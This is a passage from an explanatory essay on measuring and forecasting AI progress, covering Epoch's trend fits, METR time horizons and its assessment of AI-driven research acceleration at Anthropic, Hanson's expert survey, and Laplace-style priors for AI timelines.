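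The first two measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The logarithm curves upward only if horizons are doubling faster than before. Epoch built the third measure from mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and practice papers for a school competition. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

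In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time in years since the series began, and the other letters are numbers that Epoch fits to the data.

| Curve | Formula | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | May jump and change pace when reasoning models arrive |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet | Pace may change once |
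| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speeds up at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity at time t₀ |

A curve flexible enough to fit past scores well can still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series and measured its error in predicting the next six months of scores. It repeated this test, adding one observation at a time, until it reached the end of the series. Epoch also left out parts of the data in turn and checked whether a different curve then predicted best.

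It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. The main conclusions held in all four.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speedup since 2023. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted scores best. Reasoning models scored higher from the start, and their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

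Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine how fast progress is growing. The pace rose once and then stayed constant if the reasoning split is right, but it is still rising if the exponential curve is right.

When Epoch's researchers chose the curves, they also knew that reasoning models had arrived. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models in 2023, so the success of this curve is better evidence of what happened than of whether anyone could have predicted it. Epoch also can't separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in the same months, when companies were using more computing power on each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and a program rewards what works.

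### Why the gains cluster in mathematics and programming

Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure. For a programming problem, the model writes many attempts, a computer runs each against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to a pass. Many mathematics problems have a final answer that a computer can also check. Nobody has a comparable test for a good business plan or a promising research question.

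Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up depend heavily on these two subjects, which AI companies have deliberately worked on. Epoch suggests that WeirdML V2 may show no speedup because companies have not trained models to work with so few attempts and no tools. If so, even programming improved faster mainly under the conditions companies trained for. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

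METR has tried to measure some of what automatic checks miss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new tests of publicly available models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results measure ability at one point in time, so models could still be improving quickly at such work from a low starting point.

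There is less evidence about physical tasks such as driving and robotics. Waymo's cars have injury crashes less often than human drivers, but the gap has barely changed since their first few million driverless miles. However, many of the remaining crashes may be other drivers' fault, and the cars now drive in more cities. Brooks sees little progress since 2019 in getting humanoid robots to deliver parcels. These examples don't rule out a recent speedup in driving or robotics, but they don't support extending Epoch's finding to those fields.

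### Where the tests run out

METR can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. If a model completes most of them, many different horizons fit the results about equally well. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

METR's first time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Epoch AI lists, was already imprecise, at 289 minutes with a range from under two hours to more than twenty. METR narrowed that range in January 2026 by adding tasks, and its November update added others that take people far longer. Each extension costs more because METR pays professionals for all the hours they spend on a task.

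The tests may also not resemble real work. AI companies have begun to publish how often their models succeed at their own researchers' tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled between March and October. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from OpenAI's figures. They use the same kind of curve as METR and treat the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

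| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

These figures can support either an optimistic or a sceptical view. In seven months, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete half the time more than doubled, but the length they complete 80% of the time barely changed. The 80% estimate is fragile because it is far below the task lengths in OpenAI's figures.

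In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam emphasises the 80% horizon. He puts it at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's own number to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. Estimates converted from capability indices to METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

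Part of the gap comes from METR's use of newcomers to time its tasks. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times as fast, and correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The rest may arise because models handle some kinds of real work much better than others. OpenAI's models succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If the kind of task matters this much, a model will fail at many short tasks too, and its 80% horizon will be far below its 50% horizon.

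Naam's figures are good evidence that METR's horizons don't measure the length of job a company can hand over to AI. They are weaker evidence that progress has not sped up, because the companies' records cover less than a year and can't show the earlier pace.

### Whether AI now speeds up AI research

AI models write code and run experiments at the companies that develop them. If this makes research faster, better models help produce even better ones, and progress could keep accelerating. In the extreme case, which some people call recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI would build a better one with little human help.

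The obvious experiment is to give people tasks and randomly choose which ones they can use AI for. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower. When it tried again with newer tools, many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The researchers concluded that the new results were unreliable.

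Asking staff is easier but even less reliable. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and found the report's support for its conclusion inadequate. In October, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

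Anthropic published much lower estimates of how much faster its models were improving. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites the September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which put the rate at no less than 1.5 times the earlier pace. The figure in the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. According to Naam, Anthropic was saying at that stage that AI would soon double its pace.

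METR then made its own estimate with access to the company's internal data. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined training compute, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period began in March 2024, around the time of Epoch's break, so this would be a second speedup.

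Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

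Naam's explanation is simpler. He attributes much of Anthropic's speedup to catching up with its rivals. Epoch AI's index gives him some support. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score by any company had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so progress at the frontier had not clearly sped up again. But Epoch can only test models that companies make available. thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with an unchanged pace apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

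AI's share of the speedup is less certain than the speedup itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the central estimates of the speedup and of AI's share are both right, Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR's conclusion about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments while its training compute keeps growing at the same rate.

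Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing that evidence could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

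The hidden evidence seems to have persuaded METR's team, which, according to thezvi, had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

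Anthropic's models have therefore probably improved faster over the past year, and AI probably contributed to that. A full doubling is much less certain, and the evidence that the whole industry sped up again after 2024 is weak. METR saw no obstacle that would clearly prevent further acceleration in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

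### Why the indices can't reach earlier decades

METR's series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a time horizon of about two seconds. Epoch extended its index back only to December 2021 because just two models from 2019 and 2020 had enough scores to be included.

More work on old records would not extend either series much further back. Stanley could cross a desert and IBM's Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion, but neither could attempt a single question on these tests. In Epoch's formula, a score of zero fits any capability far enough below the test's difficulty. The index could therefore place both machines only somewhere below the first language models, without ranking them against each other or giving a rate of progress.

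Older measures can't show how the pace of progress in the 1990s compares with today's. Speech recognisers improved greatly on the Switchboard benchmark between 1995 and 2004, but nobody knows how many points that improvement would equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Even if the pace doubled in 2024, progress in the 1990s could have been much slower than today's or about as fast.

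## Forecasting from the distance already covered

No test can put the 1990s and the 2020s on one scale, but people who worked in AI through both periods can say how much they think changed. Robin Hanson, whose guess of 5 to 10 percent in twenty years appeared earlier, built a forecasting method on such judgements. He asks someone who has spent twenty years in a field of AI how far the field has come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level abilities, and whether progress has sped up or slowed down. If a field covers a share f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, then

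years left = T × (1 − f) / f

For example, a field that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would take another 380 years to cover the rest at the same rate. Hanson concluded from such numbers in 2012 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson began with the field he knew best, the use of probability in AI. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and presented a paper at a conference on the subject in 2012. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges thought 26.7% of its sentences were true of the video and 7.9% described an important event in it, which he considered good for such a hard problem. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with his estimate, and none had noticed any acceleration over the twenty years. Hanson saw a slowdown over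 thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probability had been such a big advance.

### What the experts answered

Over the next five years Hanson put the same questions to experts he met at conferences and private events. The table combines his notes with the list in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. Blank cells mean he recorded no answer about the pace.

| Year | Expert | Field | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
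|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | |
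| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early stages of human vision | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | No particular field | 5% | |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Analysis of large data sets | 5% | Faster, but only in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier | |
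| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, but only in the last five years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | |

The answers differ enormously between fields. At a constant rate, language processing would reach human level 80 years after Cardie's answer, and robotic grasping no sooner than 1,980 years after Dollar's. Experts in the same or similar fields also disagreed. Kautz's percentage for language was half of Cardie's, which adds a century to the forecast. Rossi put constraint reasoning at 10%, while Faltings and Kautz thought programs had matched or beaten people at constraint satisfaction (which includes SAT) decades earlier. They may have had different tasks in mind, in which case the percentages depend heavily on what each person counted as the field.

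In 2012, everyone who answered the question about pace reported no acceleration, but four of the six people who answered it from 2014 to 2016 reported some. Three of those four placed it in the previous two to five years, or from about 2011 onward, when deep learning was taking over image and speech recognition. The sample is tiny, but Hanson may have begun his survey just before many researchers noticed a change.

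Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. One can always find areas of great progress in hindsight, so a respondent who could define the field afterwards might choose "recognising photographs with deep networks" and report near-total success. His rule prevents this kind of selection, which also affects histories of AI that rely on benchmarks.

However, a list of fields from 1992 may include problems that human-level AI never needs to solve separately, and it leaves out fields that did not yet exist. Large language models improved at many of the listed problems at once, but hardly anyone in 1992 would have named predicting internet text as the way to make progress on analogies or computer-assisted training.

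### From 372 years to 24

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates from Hanson's answers and from a larger survey that AI Impacts ran in 2016. In the larger survey, machine learning researchers named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked in it. They then estimated how far the area had advanced since they started, as a share of the distance from its state at that time to roughly human-level ability.

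AI Impacts assumed that each field would keep its average pace so far, and that human-level AI would arrive when the median field reached human level. Mitchell's answer of 5% in twenty years, for example, implies 400 years for the whole distance. Subtracting the twenty years already spent and the eight years from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372 years, which is also the median for Hanson's whole sample.

| Group | Answers | Median years left in 2020 | Date |
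|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

When AI Impacts asked Hanson about the gap between 372 and 36 years, he said he had surveyed only people with at least twenty years in their field. Limiting the larger 2016 survey to people with that much experience raised its median to 142 years. Experience seems to explain part of the gap, though only eight people in the 2016 survey met that threshold.

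Veterans may give longer forecasts because they remember the slow years. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in twenty years while its pace doubled every five years. More than half of that progress came in the last five years. A veteran who extrapolates from all twenty years expects the rest to take another 380 years, while a colleague who arrived five years ago and extrapolates from the recent pace expects about 178, though both have judged the field's progress correctly. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overestimate how much recent progress matters. This is plausible because the survey's gap between 142 and 24 years is almost sixfold, and the acceleration in this example would produce only a twofold gap.

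In the 2016 survey, 67% of people thought that progress was speeding up, compared with 44% of those in Hanson's sample who answered the question. If the acceleration was real and continued, all of the medians are too long, but if it was a burst that would soon end, the veterans' longer average is the better guide.

The percentages were not fully consistent either. Answers about machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32 years, while answers about narrower fields such as robotics implied 44, even though machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its parts do. The overall median of 36 years matched respondents' answers when AI Impacts asked them directly when human-level AI would have an even chance of existing, but other ways of asking about the date produced less consistent answers.

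### How much the assumed pace matters

Suppose instead that the pace stays at its twenty-year average until today and then doubles every d years. The time left is

years left = d × log₂(1 + (1 − f) × T × ln 2 / (f × d))

Suppose the first 5% of the distance took 20 years (f = 5%, T = 20) and the pace doubles every 5 years from now on (d = 5). The bracket then comes to about 53.7, which is 5.7 doublings, so the remaining 95% would take about 29 years. At a constant pace it would take 380 years.

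| Share covered in 20 years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 10 years | Pace doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 years | 71 years | 41 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 48 years | 29 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 38 years | 23 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 27 years | 18 years |

Estimates of 5% and 10% for the distance covered lead to forecasts 200 years apart if the pace is constant, but only about six years apart if it doubles every five years. Hanson's question about acceleration therefore matters more to the forecast than his question about distance. Six of his roughly fifteen respondents did not answer the acceleration question, and may not have heard it.

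The forecast also depends on when past progress happened. If the pace had already been doubling every five years while the field covered its 5%, it would now be about three times the twenty-year average, and the remaining 95% would take about 21 years instead of 29. Someone who thinks most progress is recent should extrapolate from the recent pace, while someone who thinks it has been steady can use the average. But nobody has measured how quickly the pace changes on a scale from zero to human level, so the five-year doubling is only an assumption.

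Experts may also mean different things by a percentage, because Hanson's question does not specify the scale. For example, a field might need to raise some quantity from 1 unit to 1,024, which takes ten doublings, and have managed five doublings in twenty years. It is halfway there in doublings, so at the same pace it needs another twenty years. But it has gained only 31 of the 1,023 units it needs, or about 3%, and if an expert reported that share, Hanson would forecast another 640 years.

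### The resources that a constant pace would need

Computing power grew rapidly in the twenty years before Hanson's survey. If that growth produced the 5% progress an expert reported, then another 5% every twenty years would require the growth to continue, and over centuries the amount of computing power would become absurdly large.

If the cost of a calculation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years and the world economy keeps growing by 3.5% a year, then over 372 years computing would become about 10⁴⁸ times cheaper and the economy more than 10⁵ times bigger. Spending on the largest AI model could grow by the same factor as the economy. The largest training run would then grow at least 10⁵³-fold, from the roughly 10²³ FLOP of GPT-3 to about 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

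That number is physically implausible. Ordinary computers constantly erase bits, and each erasure requires a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature, all the sunlight that has reached the Earth since it formed would supply enough energy for only about 10⁵⁵ erasures. Evolution produced human intelligence using no more energy than that, so human-level AI can't require so much more.

The calculation shows that equal progress every twenty years from ever larger multiples of computing power is not a believable description of the whole path. It does not prove that AI will come soon. Either the later multiples bring much more progress than the earlier ones, or the experts overestimated the distance. Apes are a reason to expect the later multiples to bring more. A chimpanzee's brain is more than a tenth the size of a human one, and chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time that evolution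 took to produce people. Yet few experts would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities had covered even 90% of the distance.

Hanson has suggested that faster hardware is what lets researchers explore and improve new algorithms, so he can't easily reply that the growth in computing power is irrelevant. Someone else could make that reply, arguing that researchers would not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing power, and that progress depends on ideas that may keep arriving slowly. Hanson has also measured the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy, counting about twenty in three centuries.

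Counting in doublings of training compute would shorten his forecast without solving the problem. At the pre-2010 pace of one doubling every 21.3 months, 380 years contain about 214 doublings. At one doubling every six months, those 214 doublings would take 107 years, but compute would still have to grow about 10⁶⁴-fold.

The short forecasts from the 2016 survey have a milder version of this difficulty. If training compute grew fivefold a year for 36 years, it would increase about 10²⁵-fold. Most of the recent growth has come from higher spending, which can't keep rising at this rate for decades. Even respondents who judged the recent pace correctly may have been wrong to assume it would last.

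### Whether experts can see the whole distance

A researcher can remember how far a field has come, but has to guess how far it still has to go. The remaining distance would be longer than the guess if there are problems nobody has noticed yet, and shorter if a single method solves many known problems at once.

Hanson thinks guessing is reasonable because progress mostly comes in small pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he describes intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general. He points out that the few most cited research papers receive a small share of all citations, and that the biggest jumps in the performance of the best locomotives since about 1800 made up a small share of the total improvement. He accepts that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was a jump, but says computing had seen jumps at least as big in the previous seventy years.

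Whether progress comes in many small advances or a few large ones affects the chance of an early surprise as well as the average forecast. If human-level AI were 200 years away on average and could arrive in one leap at any time, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, including the next. If it requires thousands of small advances, the chance next year is close to zero. People who expect a few general principles to explain most of intelligence have little reason to accept either this conclusion or the estimates of the percentage of the distance covered, because one discovery could cover half the distance.

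Hanson also responds to the many researchers who expect human-level AI within 40 or 50 years when asked directly. He told AI Impacts that they give dates about twice as far away when asked when most people will lose their jobs, even though employers would presumably use machines that could do everything more cheaply. He attributes this to the difference between abstract and concrete thinking. People asked about AI in general rely on simple theories and forget the messy details, much as someone may feel sure their marriage is happy but unsure how next week with their partner will go. A researcher who has spent twenty years on one problem is more familiar with the remaining obstacles.

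Knowing the obstacles well can also mislead researchers, because a new method may avoid the obstacles their own methods faced. In image recognition, neural networks avoided obstacles that researchers had faced during decades of designing features by hand. Hanson allows for this possibility, since he told AI Impacts that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives remain similar. Much of the disagreement about when AI progress happened is about whether these conditions have remained similar since 2012.

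Recent forecasts give some evidence of whether experts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it even more. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd says his own 2025 article also underestimated progress. Eighteen months is a short period, and predicting next year's results is different from judging the distance to human level, but the errors were not in the direction Hanson's account of abstract thinking would suggest.

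### The early answers in hindsight

The percentages Hanson's respondents gave imply how much progress to expect by now. At Cardie's rate of one point a year, language processing would have gone from 20% in 2013 to about 33% in 2026. At Kautz's rate it would have gained only five points since 2016.

These predictions look far too low. In 2014, AI researcher Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had become usable over twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. Language models have since answered science questions as well as people with PhDs, and people still clearly do better on few of the field's standard tasks. It is debatable whether the models understand language as people do, but it is not very plausible that they have covered only a third of the distance.

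Mitchell's own field, reasoning by analogy, allows a more specific test. She is known for work on a program that solved letter puzzles, such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" At her rate, reasoning by analogy would have gained less than three points between 2012 and 2023. Around 2023, an OpenAI language model got nine out of ten such puzzles right in an informal trial. Its one mistake was on a question people might dispute. Asked what z becomes if a becomes ab, it added a b, but the intended answer was probably zy. Ten puzzles are a small sample, and letter puzzles are a small part of analogical reasoning, but they were the kind of problem researchers had in mind when they defined the field.

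Robotic grasping is harder to judge. Dollar's answer implies a gain of less than one point since 2014. Robots can now follow spoken or written instructions to handle many objects, which looks like a larger gain. But Brooks still doesn't expect dexterous hands to be generally available before 2030. Legault's 5% for robotics as a whole may also have been about right. For other fields, such as knowledge representation, it isn't clear what human level would be. Meese studies human vision, so he may have meant how well scientists understand it. If so, his answer has little bearing on AI.

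The forecasts for language therefore failed, but the estimates behind them could still have been right. The field may have covered 20% of the distance by 2013 and then sped up greatly. Or it may have been much closer to human level than Cardie thought, because the remaining problems were easier than they seemed. Either explanation undermines a constant-rate forecast, but only the speedup supports the view that most progress is recent. Later success alone can't show which explanation is correct.

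### Hanson's later forecast

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was still making news, Hanson puts his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150, much earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from his survey. He says his uncertainty is wide, but he is fairly sure that human-level AI won't arrive within thirty years and offers to bet on that. He also thinks emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains, are slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first, so his date does not rest only on progress in the fields he surveyed.

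His reason is partly personal. In 1983 he read about impressive new demonstrations of AI, concluded that machines would soon outthink people, and left his physics studies for Silicon Valley. He now says that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people misjudge distances in AI because their own minds feel simpler than they are. That is a good argument against trusting excitement about a new system, but it also counts against the percentages in his survey, unless twenty years of experience corrects the problem.

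Hanson gives more weight to where money is spent. The world economy pays far more for human workers than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, so he saw no sign that it was about to replace people. He tested a small part of this view by betting that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020) resolved against him. A billion dollars is tiny compared with the world's wages, so he could still be right that AI's share remains small. But he underestimated how quickly the revenue would grow, and his forecast of 2150 is sensitive to the same kind of mistake because it relies on AI's share of the economy rising slowly.

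## Forecasting from start dates and trend lines

Hanson's method requires an estimate of how far AI still has to go. Forecasters can do without one by counting the years people have tried and failed to build human-level AI, or by measuring a trend and extending it. They have to decide when the effort began for the first method and which past years to measure for the second, so both forecasts depend on their view of AI's past.

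### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed chance of rising each day, and that before any observations, every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of sunrises in the record after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure.

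Human-level AI has a record of failures instead. If each year counts as one trial and n years have failed, the chance of success within the next m years is

P = m / (n + m + 1)

Someone who dates the effort from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts 70 failed years by 2026, and the rule gives a 12% chance of success in the next ten years. Someone who thinks serious progress began with deep learning in 2012 counts only 14 failed years and gets 40%. So people who think earlier AI hardly worked get the more optimistic forecast, because they leave out the earlier decades of failure.

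Neither number deserves much trust. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length chosen for a trial. With two-year trials instead of one-year trials, the chance of success in the first ten years would be 83%, and with one-month trials it would be 99%.

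### A lower first guess

Davidson keeps the method but replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds. If that is 1/N, and failures lower the estimate about as quickly as he thinks reasonable, the formula becomes

P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

When N is 2, this is Laplace's rule. In general, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, so with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, someone in 1956 would have given the job a 50% chance of being finished within 299 years.

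To choose N, Davidson looked at other hard problems. Eleven major achievements of science and engineering took a median of 75 years, although a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transform work and society have been very rare, which suggests a probability below 1 in 130. He considers all these comparisons weak and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value.

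The table applies his formula to the ten years after 2026, with one trial a year.

| First-trial probability | Effort began in 1956 | Effort began in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 50 | 7.8% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule, where 70 years of failure lower the estimated chance of success in the next year from 50% to 1.4%. It hardly matters if the first estimate is 1 in 300. Someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from 70 years of failure, so their estimate falls only from 0.33% to 0.27%. This is why Davidson says that the lack of success so far is not strong evidence against success soon, but it also means that his forecast is determined mostly by his first guess.

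The record of failure does help us choose between first guesses. Someone who in 1956 considered Laplace's rule and the 1 in 300 version equally plausible should now give Laplace's rule a weight of less than 2%, because 70 years of failure would be very unlikely under that rule.

Davidson also considers starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, and in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to save themselves work. Technology advanced so slowly for most of the time since 5000 BC that he gives those years much less weight, and the whole period counts as 139 to 220 trials. Weighting all seven thousand years equally would make success soon look almost impossible. With his weighting and a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, starting in 5000 BC roughly halves the forecast.

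The method is designed to ignore how capable AI already is. Davidson thought this made its short-term forecasts too high, because the systems of 2021 were far from human level. That objection is weaker now that a single model can do well at research mathematics, programming and science questions. Ignoring current capabilities could instead make the forecasts too low.

Davidson also accepts that a constant chance of success per trial is unrealistic, because researchers probably have to solve several problems in turn. He simulated this and found that success was much less likely in the early years, but after about fifty years the yearly chance was within a factor of two of what the simple formula gives. By that point in the simulation, only one problem might be left. Anyone confident that many separate problems remain should therefore expect a lower chance than Davidson does.

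### Years, researchers or computing power

Counting each year as one trial gives 1965 and 2025 equal weight, although AI research used far more people and computing power in 2025. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the compute used to train the largest system so far. Under either definition, faster growth means more trials per year.

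His estimates from 2021 are for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, effort began in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

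The central estimate doubles when he counts researchers, because he thinks AI research has grown by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. It nearly doubles again when he counts computing power, which was getting cheaper while companies spent much more on it. He combined these approaches, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

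Laplace's rule exaggerates the chances of success, but it shows how much they depend on whether each trial is a year or a doubling of training compute. Compute has doubled about 60 times since 1958, and ten more years of fivefold annual growth would add about 23 doublings. The rule gives a 27% chance of success in those ten years if each doubling is a trial, and 12% if each year is. Starting the count in 2012, about 28 doublings ago, raises these to 44% and 40%.

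The dispute about when the effort began therefore matters less when progress is measured in doublings of compute. The years before 2012 make up four fifths of the time since 1956 but only about half of the doublings. But the forecast now depends on how fast compute will grow. If companies stopped increasing their spending and relied on cheaper chips alone, compute would double only about six times in ten years, and the forecast would fall from 27% to 9%.

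Compute has grown much faster than in Davidson's cautious scenario. He supposed that by 2036 the largest training run might cost $100 million, with each calculation costing a hundredth of its 2020 price, which would buy about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nearly all the trials he expected by 2036 in that scenario had therefore taken place eleven years early, without producing AGI. On his method, this slightly lowers the chance that any one further trial succeeds, but many more trials may take place before 2036 than he assumed.

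### Extending METR's trend

Trend extrapolation uses the evidence of capability that Davidson leaves out. If a quantity keeps doubling every d days, the time it needs to grow from its present value to a target is

time = d × log₂(target / present value)

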